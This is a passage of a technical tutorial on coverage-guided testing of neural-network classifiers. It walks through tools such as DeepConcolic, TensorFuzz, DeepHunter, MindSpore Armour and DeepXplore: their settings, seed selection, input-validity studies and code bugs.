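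DeepConcolic has a similar command, `deepconcolic.dbnabstr`, to prepare for its feature criteria. It took less than a minute on 10,000 clothing images. The log is worth checking because the command may create a different number of intervals than requested. With `--num-intervals 3 --extended-discr`, it created five intervals per feature in the clothing example and three in the activity example.

DeepConcolic needs a linear-programming solver for searches that limit the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single input value. This command shows which solver it will use:

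```
python3 -c 'from deepconcolic import lp; lp.pulp_check()'
```

In Berthier and colleagues' example, it selected `COIN_CMD` with a time limit of ten minutes. Solvers with names ending in `_CMD` write every problem to disk and start a separate process to solve it. Berthier and colleagues report that solvers Python can call directly, such as CPLEX, are much faster. Searches that limit the L0 distance (the number of changed values) use a different method and don't need the solver.

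### A dry run and a sandbox

The option `--setup-only` makes DeepConcolic stop just before the search begins. The tester can use it to check the model, layers and criterion:

```
python3 -m deepconcolic.main --dataset fashion_mnist \
  --model saved_models/fashion_mnist_medium.h5 --outputs outs/check \
  --layers activation activation_1 activation_2 \
  --criterion nc --norm linf --setup-only
```

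A dry run can't reveal whether the targets are reachable or how long the solver will take, so a short real run should follow.

Berthier and colleagues warn that academic tools used in unforeseen ways could, in the worst case, delete whole directories. For Debian-based Linux systems, they supply a script that uses the program bubblewrap to start a restricted shell:

```
HISTFILE=.histfile tuto-scripts/bwrap-shell.sh /bin/bash
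```

Programs started from this shell can write only to the current directory and `/tmp`. The only copy of a model should therefore be kept outside the DeepConcolic directory. The script may also fail on network drives.

### Choosing the seeds

Misclassified inputs make poor seeds because the tester has already found those failures without any search, and a mutant with the same wrong label would add nothing. DeepConcolic selects correctly classified seeds itself. MindSpore's code takes each seed as an image with its label but does not check whether the network classifies it correctly, so the tester has to remove misclassified seeds first.

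The number of seeds varies widely. DeepConcolic starts from one random seed unless the tester sets `--init`, and Berthier and colleagues use 100 in several examples. Xie and colleagues gave DeepHunter 500 random seeds per dataset. One seed is often too few for DeepConcolic's solver-based search, which looks for new inputs close to existing ones and so can't reach a target far from all of them. One run on the activity data stalled with a single seed but made progress with 100.

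Vekariya and colleagues used every correctly classified test image, from 7,400 for CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) to 24,166 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then measured how many of these seeds led to at least one failure in 15,000 iterations, using three ways of choosing the next seed:

- TensorFuzz's method picks at random from six inputs, normally the five newest in the queue and one from anywhere in it.
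- DeepHunter's method makes an input less likely to be chosen each time it is mutated. After g mutations, its selection probability is max(1 − g/γ, p_min), where γ sets how fast the probability falls and p_min is the lowest value allowed.
- Equalized Sampling, Vekariya and colleagues' own method, counts all mutations of inputs descended from the same original seed and skips that family once the count exceeds 100.

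On average over four datasets, TensorFuzz's method got failures from 7.0% of the seeds, DeepHunter's from 64.6% and Equalized Sampling from 77.6%. On SVHN, DeepHunter's method and Equalized Sampling were almost level, at 48.1% and 48.8%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN seeds fail to trigger new coverage. If each iteration picks one seed, a simpler explanation for part of the result is that 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds.

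The cap of 100 may also matter less than it seems, since changing it to values between 50 and 250 altered seed use by only about one percentage point. With roughly 10,000 seeds, 15,000 iterations pick each seed only 1.5 times on average, so much of the gain may come from taking seeds from the queue in turn. A tester with many seeds still needs enough iterations to use them.

Random selection does not guarantee a balance between classes. If a tester draws 500 seeds from CIFAR-100's 7,400 correctly classified images, each class gets five on average, but the chance that at least one class gets none is close to even. Keeping only correctly classified images also removes more images from the classes that the network misclassifies most often. Drawing the same number from every class avoids both problems. The choice of classes can also affect a study's results. Riccio and Tonella used only the digit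 5 and pictures of pizza to save computation, so their results may not hold for other classes.

### Distance limits and other oracle rules

DeepConcolic rejects a new input if its distance from the original exceeds the threshold set by `--norm-factor`, which is 1/4 by default. For L-infinity distance on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this allows every pixel to change by up to about 64 of 255 grey levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds the limit, even though a person would hardly notice it. Under L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, that change is small, but a slight brightening of the whole image is large.

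Berthier and colleagues define the threshold only for L-infinity, and it is unclear how DeepConcolic applies 1/4 to a count of changed values. In their logs, the tool accepted a clothing image with 14 changed pixels but rejected an activity record with 13 changed values as "too far from original input". Testers who use L0 should look for that message before assuming the limit works as intended.

Two other options set a minimum change, so that the solver doesn't return a nearly identical input. Each time DeepConcolic sets up a problem for the solver, it draws the minimum at random from this range:

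from `--lb-hard` to `--lb-hard` + `--lb-noise`

The defaults for images are 1/255 and 1/10, so the minimum for the largest pixel change is between 1 and about 26 grey levels. For other data, `--lb-hard` defaults to 1/100. A high minimum can make the problem unsolvable if the only inputs that reach the target are very close to the original.

Distance limits are a poor test of plausibility when the input values depend on one another. The activity records contain 561 measurements calculated from the same few sensors, so changing one measurement alone can produce a record of a movement that no body could make. The option `--filters LOF` adds a check based on the local outlier factor. It finds the training records nearest to the new input and compares the density of data around the input with the density around those neighbours. If the data are much sparser around the input, DeepConcolic rejects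 it.

By default, this filter uses cosine distance, which compares the proportions between values but ignores their overall size. Doubling all 561 values would not change the distance, so the filter also needs a limit on the size of the change.

DeepHunter changes images in eight ways. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four are geometric (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). Pixel changes may be repeated, but Xie and colleagues allow at most one geometric change between an original seed and any of its descendants, because in their experience repeated geometric changes tend to produce invalid images. DeepHunter counts any change of label as a failure.

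MindSpore Armour follows the same rule about geometric changes and adds a check on pixels. According to a comment in its code, a mutant is valid if fewer than 2% of its pixels changed, or if no pixel changed by as much as 51 (0.2 × 255). The code below the comment applies the limits the wrong way round:

| Change to a 32 × 32 greyscale image | Rule in the comment | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
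| One pixel, from 0 to 255 | accept | reject |
| Every pixel, by 30 | accept | accept |
| Every pixel, by 200 | reject | accept |

A tester can fix this by swapping the two limits in the function `_is_trans_valid`, but two problems would remain. The limits assume pixel values from 0 to 255, so images scaled from 0 to 1, like those in MindSpore's example, always pass. The check also compares a mutant only with its immediate parent, so small changes can add up over several generations.

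Vekariya and colleagues set no distance limits because they want to test fog, rain, motion blur and changes in lighting, which alter most of an image's pixels while leaving its subject recognizable. This is reasonable for a camera on a car, but the images stay readable only if each effect is kept weak enough. Their runs produced about 1.54 million failures, far too many for people to inspect individually.

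### How often generated inputs are invalid

Berthier and colleagues assume that, for images, any combination of pixel colours is a valid input. DeepConcolic's images did very badly by another standard in a 2021 study by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They tested DeepConcolic, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, a 2018 tool that adds noise to images, on four networks trained on MNIST digits and four trained on SVHN.

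To judge validity, Dola and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the same data as each classifier. This network compresses and then reconstructs images, and does so better for images like those it was trained on. They set the cut-off for reconstruction quality that best separated real test images from images of unrelated things, such as clothes for MNIST. The resulting validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of real MNIST images and 2.4% of real SVHN images.

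On average, it rejected 42% of the generated tests, including every one of DeepConcolic's. DeepXplore's rejection rate depended on the kind of change. On MNIST, covering part of the image with a small patch made more than 90% of its tests invalid, while blacking out small squares made fewer than 1% invalid. DLFuzz's rate was between 36% and 46% on three MNIST networks but below 1% on the fourth.

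The choice of validator greatly affected how many tests counted as valid. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, another model that estimates how likely an image is, the new validator rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests and all of DeepConcolic's tests on both datasets.

Riccio and Tonella also asked people to judge validity. They count an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looks unrealistic. Five tools each generated 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and four of them generated 20 each for ImageNet. In all, 220 people took part. Two of them labelled each image or marked it as not belonging to the task, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images whose validity the two disagreed on.

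The table gives their results for the three tools that can use coverage. Sinvad, the only new one here, alters the compressed code that a generative model turns into an image. The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates the share of reported failures that were real.

| Task | Tool | Valid, by Dola and colleagues' validator | Valid, by people | Valid images that kept their label | Real failures |
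|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% | 50% |

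The ImageNet figures are rough because they come from at most 20 images per tool. The SVHN figures may be too favourable because the two people disagreed on whether roughly a quarter to a third of the images were valid, and those images were probably the least clear.

People accepted many MNIST images that the automatic validator rejected. Real MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so faint noise makes an image unlike the training data without making it harder to read. Dola and colleagues' 42% is therefore probably higher than the share of tests a person would reject. Riccio and Tonella did not test DeepConcolic, so their results don't show whether people would reject all of its images too. On ImageNet, however, the validator accepted every image, including Sinvad's meaningless jumbles of realistic textures.

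A valid input can still lose its original label, and these validators can't detect that. Sinvad turned some house numbers into clear pictures of a different digit, then reported failures because the label had changed, even though the network may well have read the new digit correctly. Across all five tools, only 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their original label.

### How invalid inputs inflate coverage and failures

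A conventional program usually sends invalid inputs to separate error-handling code, so they add little to the coverage of its main code. A neural network processes both kinds of input with the same neurons, so invalid inputs can raise its coverage. Dola and colleagues compared the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images that DeepXplore made for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The valid images activated 36 neurons, and adding the invalid ones raised the total to 42. The same comparison with DLFuzz's images showed no increase.

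Invalid tests are especially likely to inflate coverage on criteria that reward unusual activations. For three of the four MNIST networks, DeepXplore's valid tests scored zero on both NBC and SNAC, so all the coverage on those criteria came from invalid tests. KMNC on LeNet-4 was 7.1% with the valid tests alone and 62.4% with all tests, though part of that gap may be due to the larger number of tests.

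Failure counts rise because the usual oracle reports an error even when a mutation has changed the image's true class and the network has labelled it correctly. This matters more for better networks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 mutants change class, and a weak network and a strong one both label all 20 correctly. If the weak network also makes 100 real errors, 17% of its reported failures are false. If the strong network makes only five, 80% are false. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella did find that images that cause wrong answers are more likely to be invalid when the network is good.

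One remedy is to make validity part of the search. Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's estimate to DeepXplore's objective and got more than five times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same autoencoder guided the search and determined which tests counted as valid, so these figures don't show that people would accept more of the images.

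*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) points out that generative models capture the features of an image but tend to filter out changes to individual pixels. Searching only a generative model's compressed codes can therefore miss failures caused by pixel noise.

More recent work again involves people in judging test inputs. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of how much two images differ and improves the validator through active learning, in which a person labels selected examples. This method was at least 12.9% more accurate on average than earlier ones. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports that keeping a generative model's codes closer to their average raised the share of MNIST tests that people accepted from 44% to 80%. Only two people assessed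 the images, and the 44% figure is based on only 25 images.

Guo and colleagues found that many studies of coverage-guided testing show a few examples as evidence that their generated images look natural. Authors can pick the examples that look best, so a random sample of the failures is much better evidence. If people accept 80 of 100 randomly chosen failures, they would probably accept between 72% and 88% of all the failures. The form they fill in should list each possible problem separately. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) separately measures whether an image kept its label, how realistic it looks, and how often people were unsure. If many images have changed class, the tester should reduce the size of the mutations, even if an automatic validator accepts every image.

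## Generating inputs by mutation: TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and MindSpore Armour

Mutation-based tools make random changes to seed inputs. They improve on blind guessing by adding mutants that increase coverage to the queue as new seeds, so small changes can build up over many generations. The tools differ mainly in which input they mutate next and which mutants they keep.

### TensorFuzz

Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain described one of the first such tools in *TensorFuzz*, which appeared in July 2018 and at a conference in 2019. TensorFuzz runs mutants through the network in batches. For each mutant, it records a set of activations, which it uses to check whether the mutant is new, and whatever the tester's own oracle needs, such as the predicted label.

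TensorFuzz uses FLANN, an open-source library for approximate nearest-neighbour search, to find the stored input whose activations are closest to the mutant's. The mutant counts as new if the distance between their activations exceeds a chosen limit L. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from recording only the output layer, or only the layer before it.

This rule can disagree with neuron coverage. In Sun and colleagues' toy network, the seed (0.1, 0) gives the first hidden layer the activations (0.4, 0, 0). With L = 0.3, two mutants of that seed get opposite verdicts:

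| Mutant | Activations | Distance from the seed's | New by distance? | New by neuron coverage, threshold 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0) | 0.22 | no | yes |
| (0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.40 | yes | no |

The distance rule can still count inputs as new after every neuron has been active, but the threshold L needs tuning for each network. In *DeepSmartFuzzer*, Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) found the original setting so low for their digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers that every slight mutation counted as new. They settled on thresholds between 3² and 30² for four small networks.

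TensorFuzz strongly favours recent inputs. A stored input's weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit of time since it was added. If one input arrives per unit, TensorFuzz picks the newest 63% of the time and one of the five newest more than 99% of the time. Odena and Goodfellow reasoned that a mutant that has just reached new coverage is the most likely to lead to more. They found that uniform random selection also worked acceptably, but more slowly.

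TensorFuzz mutates images only by adding random noise. An optional L-infinity limit applies to the distance from the original seed, not from the immediate parent, so repeated mutations can't exceed it in total. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, inserts or replaces one character at a time.

Odena and Goodfellow first used TensorFuzz to find numerical errors rather than ordinary misclassifications. They looked for inputs that make a network output NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined calculations such as 0/0). They trained a digit classifier with a loss function they had deliberately written badly. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no MNIST image produced a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an input that did in all ten of its runs, while ten runs of random search with 100,000 samples each found none. NaN is wrong whatever the image shows, so the oracle is as reliable as a crash is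 for AFL. A gradient would be little help in the search because nothing measures how close an ordinary number is to NaN. Odena and Goodfellow planted the fault themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such faults are.

The second use was to compare a network with a quantized copy of itself. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network runs faster or fits on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow cut a digit classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They then ran TensorFuzz, keeping each mutated image within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 from the original, and it found a disagreement for about 70% of the images they tried. Random search found none with the same number of mutations.

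No one has to label these images, because two different answers can't both be right. But the 70% is a poor measure of how much accuracy the 16-bit version loses. If rounding changes the outputs only slightly, the two versions can disagree only where the top two labels are almost tied, so TensorFuzz was in effect looking for near-ties. It could search widely for them, because a distance of 0.4 lets each pixel change by up to 102 of 255 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1.

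Odena and Goodfellow also tested a small character-level language model they trained on Shakespeare. They ran TensorFuzz and random search for 24 hours each, looking for opening text that would make the model repeat a word too often or output one of ten forbidden words. Both searches made the model repeat words too often. TensorFuzz got it to output six of the forbidden words, and random search got it to output one.

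### DeepHunter

DeepHunter, which Xie and colleagues released in 2019, uses the eight image transformations described in the previous section instead of plain noise. It is also more likely to pick inputs that it has mutated less often, so it does not keep returning to the newest ones.

If the network gives a mutant a different label from the original seed, DeepHunter saves it as a failure and does not mutate it again. If the label is the same and the mutant adds coverage, DeepHunter adds it to the queue. It discards the rest. The network therefore gives every intermediate image between a seed and a failure the same label as the seed.

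These chains can be long. The developers' web page *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results* shows a handwritten 3 that went through 14 successive mutations before the network got it wrong. By then, a ring of dots surrounded the digit, roughly in the shape of a rectangle or a zero. The developers say that simple, unguided random mutation would have great difficulty producing such a test.

After making the activation profile, the tester starts the search from the command line. In this example, based on Xie and colleagues' instructions, the words in capitals are placeholders:

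```
python image_fuzzer.py \
  -i my_seeds -o my_results \
  -model my_network -profile my_profile \
  -criteria CRITERION -select METHOD \
  -random 0 -max_iteration 2000
```

| Option | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `-i` | the directory that holds the seeds |
| `-o` | the output directory, with separate folders for the queue and the failures |
| `-model` | the network to test |
| `-profile` | the activation profile |
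| `-criteria` | the coverage criterion: NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC or TKNC |
| `-random` | 0 for a run guided by coverage, 1 for an unguided run |
| `-select` | how to choose the next seed: by how often DeepHunter has already mutated it, uniformly at random, or by the methods of TensorFuzz or DeepTest |
| `-max_iteration` | the maximum number of iterations |

DeepTest is a 2018 tool for self-driving networks that, like TensorFuzz, favours new inputs. Xie and colleagues do not list the names that `-criteria` and `-select` accept, so the tester has to look them up in the code. An unguided run with the same seeds and iteration limit takes little compute, and without it the tester cannot tell whether coverage helped.

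### What DeepHunter's experiment compares

Xie and colleagues tested LeNet-4 on MNIST and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. From 500 seeds per network, they ran 2,000 iterations in each configuration. An iteration on LeNet-4 took about 0.24 seconds, so a full run took about eight minutes. These are the errors found on LeNet-4:

| Coverage criterion | Seed selection | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| NC | by past use | 2,096 |
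| TKNC | by past use | 2,032 |
| SNAC | by past use | 1,858 |
| NBC | by past use | 1,743 |
| KMNC | by past use | 1,124 |
| NC | uniform | 2,030 |
| NC | TensorFuzz's | 680 |
| NC | DeepTest's | 677 |
| none (unguided) | – | 390 |

The best guided run found more than five times as many errors as the unguided one. Xie and colleagues conclude that guidance generally finds more errors than random testing, and that neuron coverage tends to guide best. They report only one count per configuration, without saying how much it varies between runs. They also count failing images rather than separate faults, and many of the 2,096 failures from 500 seeds must be mutants of the same seed.

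The gap is hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues don't say whether the unguided run could mutate its own mutants. If it always went back to the 500 original seeds, each of its tests was one step from a real photograph or digit, while the guided runs could accumulate changes over many steps. Images changed 14 times will probably fool a network more often than images changed once, regardless of how they were selected. The developers' remark about "simple random mutation" suggests a one-step comparison but doesn't confirm it. It is also unclear whether TensorFuzz's random baseline could mutate its own mutants. A fairer control would keep a random selection of the mutants that passed, at the same rate as the guided run, and mutate those.

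Neuron coverage also has few targets on a network this small. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) counts 148 neurons in LeNet-4. If DeepHunter counts them the same way, at most 148 mutants can join the queue by activating a new neuron, and the real number must be lower because the seeds already activate many. Demir and colleagues' own version of DeepHunter found no mutant that raised neuron coverage on LeNet-4 in two hours, though they used a threshold of 0.75 and may have started from a fuller test set.

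So a small number of kept mutants would have to account for most of the 1,706 extra errors. That is possible, since one image close to a wrong label can have hundreds of failing descendants. But the gap could also come from another difference between the guided and unguided modes, such as the number of mutants per iteration. Long chains alone don't explain the results either. KMNC has many more targets than NC and should let far more mutants into the queue, yet it led to about half as many errors.

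TensorFuzz's seed selection probably did poorly because it favours the newest inputs. When mutants rarely join the queue, those inputs stay the same for a long time, so the method keeps mutating the same few images. This is consistent with Vekariya and colleagues' later finding that TensorFuzz's method got failures from only 7% of the seeds.

The run labelled "Random" reached higher KMNC coverage than the runs using TensorFuzz's and DeepTest's seed selection, which surprised Xie and colleagues. "Random" is probably the run without coverage guidance, because uniform seed selection has its own curve. If so, it outperformed two searches that were guided by KMNC. The choice of seed therefore seems to matter at least as much as coverage guidance in these experiments, and spreading the mutations over all the seeds is the safer choice.

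### MindSpore Armour

MindSpore Armour offers a version of DeepHunter's method as a Python class, `Fuzzer`. This is a shortened version of the example in MindSpore's source code:

```
mutate_config = [
    {'method': 'GaussianBlur',
     'params': {'ksize': [1, 2, 3, 5], 'auto_param': [True, False]}},
    {'method': 'Rotate',
     'params': {'angle': [20, 90], 'auto_param': [False, True]}}]

nc = KMultisectionNeuronCoverage(model, train_images,
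                                 segmented_num=100, incremental=True)
samples, gt_labels, preds, strategies, metrics = Fuzzer(model).fuzzing(
    mutate_config, initial_seeds, nc, max_iters=100)
```

The configuration lists the permitted mutations and their possible settings. Of the 18 methods, nine change pixel values, six change the geometry, and three are gradient-based adversarial attacks. The configuration must include at least one pixel-value method. The example uses random numbers as images and labels, so it is meant only to show the syntax. Anyone who adapts it for real digits should remove the 90-degree rotation, which can make a digit unreadable.

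The loop works as follows:

1. Measure the coverage of the seeds.
2. Take a random seed out of the list and make 20 mutants of it, each with one randomly chosen method. Drop any that fail the pixel check.
3. Run the network on the remaining mutants and calculate how much coverage each one adds.
4. Store every mutant with its seed's label, the network's prediction and the method used.
5. Add a mutant to the list of seeds if its coverage gain exceeds a threshold.
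6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty or the iteration limit, 10,000 by default, runs out.

`Fuzzer` differs from DeepHunter in two ways that affect the results. It mutates each seed in only one iteration, so it doesn't select seeds by past use. More importantly, step 5 doesn't check the prediction, so a mutant that the network already gets wrong can become a seed. Its descendants will often have the same wrong label, and a single mistake can then lead to dozens of reported failures.

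The loop can also end early. It stops when taking out a seed leaves the list empty, and it doesn't mutate that last seed. The full example has eight seeds, so if no mutant adds coverage, the run ends after seven iterations instead of 100. A run that starts with one seed generates no inputs.

`Fuzzer` calculates gains slowly. It measures coverage for the first mutant, then for the first two together, and so on up to all 20. Including the predictions, it runs 230 images through the network to assess 20 mutants.

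The setting `incremental=True` appears to make the coverage object keep results from earlier calls. If it does, a mutant counts as new only if it covers something that no earlier input in the run covered. Without those results, the code would compare most mutants only with earlier ones from the same seed, and nearly all of them would count as new.

For KMNC, the developers intended a stricter threshold in step 5: 0.1 divided by k, the number of sections. For every other criterion, the threshold is 0. The code never applies the stricter value because of a mistake in the line that checks which criterion is in use:

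```
if coverage is isinstance(coverage, KMultisectionNeuronCoverage):
```

The function `isinstance` returns `True` or `False`, and `is` then checks whether the coverage object is that same value. This check always fails, so the threshold is always 0. Deleting `coverage is` from this line fixes the error. MindSpore's release 1.5 contains the same line.

By the KMNC formula, a gain of 0.1/k means one new section for every ten neurons. On a network with 1,000 neurons, a mutant should therefore have to reach more than 100 new sections to become a seed, but the code accepts a mutant that reaches only one. The list fills with mutants that add little coverage, and because `Fuzzer` picks from it at random, the original seeds are picked less often.

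At the end, `Fuzzer` returns all the mutants, whether they passed or failed, and the tester has to compare labels with predictions to find the failures. With the default settings, a run can hold 200,000 images in memory. That is manageable for small greyscale images, but 200,000 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels need about 120 gigabytes. The report contains three numbers:

- `Accuracy` is the share of all mutants that kept their seed's label. It mixes blurred images with adversarial attacks, so a tester who wants to know about ordinary image changes should leave the attacks out of the configuration.
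- `Attack_success_rate` is the share of attack mutants that fooled the network. If every attack succeeds, the code returns `None` instead of 1, the same value as when there were no attacks.
- `Coverage_metrics` is the coverage that the criterion gives for the returned mutants.

The guide *ai fuzzer*, for an early release, describes command-line example scripts, such as `python lenet5_mnist_coverage.py`. These scripts record only the neurons of the last layer, so their KMNC, NBC and SNAC scores aren't comparable with those of a network whose code records five layers.

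### Tree search, trained generators and larger batches

Later tools keep the loop but choose mutations more deliberately instead of at random. DeepSmartFuzzer, which Demir and colleagues developed in 2019, treats the choice of mutations as a game. It divides the image into nine regions, and each move picks a region and then a change to it (contrast, brightness or blur). The score is the increase in coverage.

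DeepSmartFuzzer chooses how to change images using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. The search tries sequences of changes, mostly those that have scored well but also some it has seldom tried. DeepSmartFuzzer applies the same changes to a whole batch of images and adds the best version of the batch to the test set if that version raised coverage.

Demir and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 new inputs per tool and averaged three runs. The table shows some of the increases in coverage, in percentage points except in the last row:

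| Network and criterion | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | DeepSmartFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, NC | 0.51 | 0.13 | 2.16 |
| LeNet-5, KMNC | 1.77 | 0.75 | 1.99 |
| LeNet-4, NBC | 13.15 | 0 | 11.50 |
| LeNet-1, TensorFuzz's clusters | 29 | 0.3 | 205 |

DeepSmartFuzzer did best in most cases, but it often took longer. For KMNC on LeNet-5, it needed more than the two hours DeepHunter took. When no mutation raises coverage, the tree search has no score to guide it and becomes a random search. This happened with neuron coverage on LeNet-1, where none of the tools made any progress.

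DeepSmartFuzzer's inputs fooled LeNet-1 17% to 18% of the time with KMNC or TensorFuzz's clusters, and about 6% of the time with NBC or SNAC. Demir and colleagues don't give this rate for the other two tools, so there is no evidence that the tree search finds more failures, although it does reach more coverage.

CAGFuzz, also from 2019, makes its mutants with a trained generator. Zhang and colleagues split a dataset in half and train a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that convert images between the styles of the two halves. An image converted to the other style and back looks almost like the original, and CAGFuzz uses the small differences as its mutation. A separate image classifier, VGG-19, then turns the original and the mutant into lists of 4,096 numbers each. CAGFuzz accepts the mutant only if the two lists have a cosine similarity above 0.9. The researchers assume that an accepted mutant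 keeps the original image's label.

CAGFuzz's unusual coverage check keeps a mutant that activates more neurons than its parent did, say 35 instead of 32, even if earlier tests have already activated all 35. A mutant that activates fewer neurons than its parent fails the check, even if one of them has never been active before. The check therefore selects images that activate many neurons at once, which may not increase the total number of neurons the tests have covered.

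Zhang and colleagues report 894 errors on MNIST, 284 on CIFAR-10 and 720 on ImageNet from 2,000 generated images per dataset. They report 670, 193 and 456 for DeepHunter, but they had no copy of its code, so they recreated only its eight transformations. The comparison is therefore between two sets of image changes, not the full fuzzers. The results also depend on the assumption that images with similar VGG-19 features have the same label, which the team didn't check by asking people to label the failures.

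The most recent of these tools, described in Zhang and Sui's *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), is designed for speed. Zhang and Sui criticize existing fuzzers for handling one input per iteration, although graphics processors can run a whole batch in almost the same time. TensorFuzz does run the network on batches, but it mutates inputs and checks coverage outside the batch calculations. Zhang and Sui's PyTorch tool does every step of the loop on a batch.

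It also sizes each mutation in proportion to the range the tester allows for that input value. With a scale of 0.1, a value that may vary between 0 and 1 moves in steps of 0.1, and one limited to between 0.40 and 0.42 moves in steps of 0.002. This should be useful for sensor data like the activity records. It matters less for images under a single L-infinity limit, because nearly every pixel has the same range.

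In tests on six image classifiers, the tool processed up to 40 times as many inputs as a one-at-a-time version and found four times as many failures in the same time. The advantage over DeepHunter may be smaller, because DeepHunter found 2,096 errors in 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4 and so must already test more than one mutant per iteration. Zhang and Sui's loop also puts failing inputs back in the queue, as MindSpore Armour's does, so some of the additional failures may be slight variations on earlier ones.

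## Generating inputs with gradients: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Adapt

A tool that mutates at random finds out what a change does only after trying it. A gradient gives the direction of a useful change in advance. For an input x and a neuron n with value fₙ(x), the gradient is

G = ∂fₙ(x)/∂x

It lists how fast the neuron's value rises as each input value rises. A program calculates it with the chain rule, working back layer by layer from the neuron to the input, and one such pass covers every pixel. Training uses almost the same calculation, but it holds the input fixed and adjusts the weights, while a testing tool holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The tool then moves the input by a step of size s:

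new x = x + s × G

The gradient of the toy network's neuron that computes −2x₂ is (0, −2), so a step from the seed (0.1, 0) with s = 0.05 lowers x₂ to −0.1 and activates the neuron.

Using gradients to activate an inactive neuron works only with the neuron's value before ReLU. After ReLU, an inactive neuron outputs 0 and usually still outputs 0 when the input changes slightly, so its gradient is 0 and doesn't show how to change the input. A tool that reads the value after ReLU may therefore be unable to activate the neuron this way.

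### DeepXplore's joint objective

DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task (three at a time in Pei and colleagues' experiments). It takes an unlabelled seed to which all the networks give the same label c, picks one network j at random, and changes the input so as to increase

Σ over k ≠ j of Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence in label c.

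- The sum keeps the other networks' confidence in c high.
- The term with λ₁ lowers network j's confidence in c.
- The term with λ₂ raises neuron n, which DeepXplore picks at random at each step from the neurons that no test has activated yet.

When the networks disagree, DeepXplore saves the input, updates its coverage record and moves on to the next seed. It cycles through the seeds until it reaches the coverage the tester asked for.

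The disagreement reveals an error, as in TensorFuzz's test of a quantized network, so nobody has to label the new input. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this a pseudo-oracle, a substitute that testers of conventional software used when they had no reference answer. A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. When Pei and colleagues needed labels for retraining, they used the majority's answer, which can also be wrong.

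### One step with small numbers

Suppose networks A and B sort two-pixel images into cars and faces, and answer "car" when their confidence in it is above 0.5. DeepXplore has picked B as the network to change. Near the seed (0.5, 0.5), the three quantities are

- A's confidence in "car": 0.5 + 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂
- B's confidence in "car": 0.3 + 0.8x₁ − 0.2x₂
- the target neuron, before ReLU: 2x₂ − 1.2

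With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the gradient of the objective is

(0.4, 0.2) − (0.8, −0.2) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (−0.4, 0.6)

A step size of 0.5 changes the image by (−0.2, 0.3):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| A's confidence in "car" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| B's confidence in "car" | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Target neuron | −0.2 | 0.4 |

B now outputs "face", A still outputs "car", and the neuron is active, so one step has met both goals, though real searches usually need more steps.

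DeepXplore adjusts the gradient before each step to keep the result realistic. Under the lighting constraint, it averages the gradient's entries and makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the average's sign. Here the average is 0.1, so both pixels get brighter. That raises A's and B's confidence equally, so the only goal it helps with is activating the neuron. A constraint can thus rule out the change that would have made the networks disagree.

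Two other image constraints imitate a blocked or dirty camera lens. One confines the changes to a single small rectangle, and the other only allows several tiny squares to be darkened. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, but can't remove entries or change the code.

### Running DeepXplore

The original code needs Python 2.7.12, TensorFlow 1.3.0 and Keras 2.0.8. It has a separate directory for each dataset, and the README by Pei and colleagues gives the same command for all of them:

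```
cd MNIST
python gen_diff.py
```

The README doesn't list the script's arguments, so the tester has to look up their names and order in `gen_diff.py`. It lists instructions for testing other networks as "Coming soon". The README does recommend fixing the random seed, with `random.seed(1)` and `np.random.seed(1)`, to make runs repeatable.

These are the settings that matter, with the values Pei and colleagues used in their main experiment on images:

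| Setting | Effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
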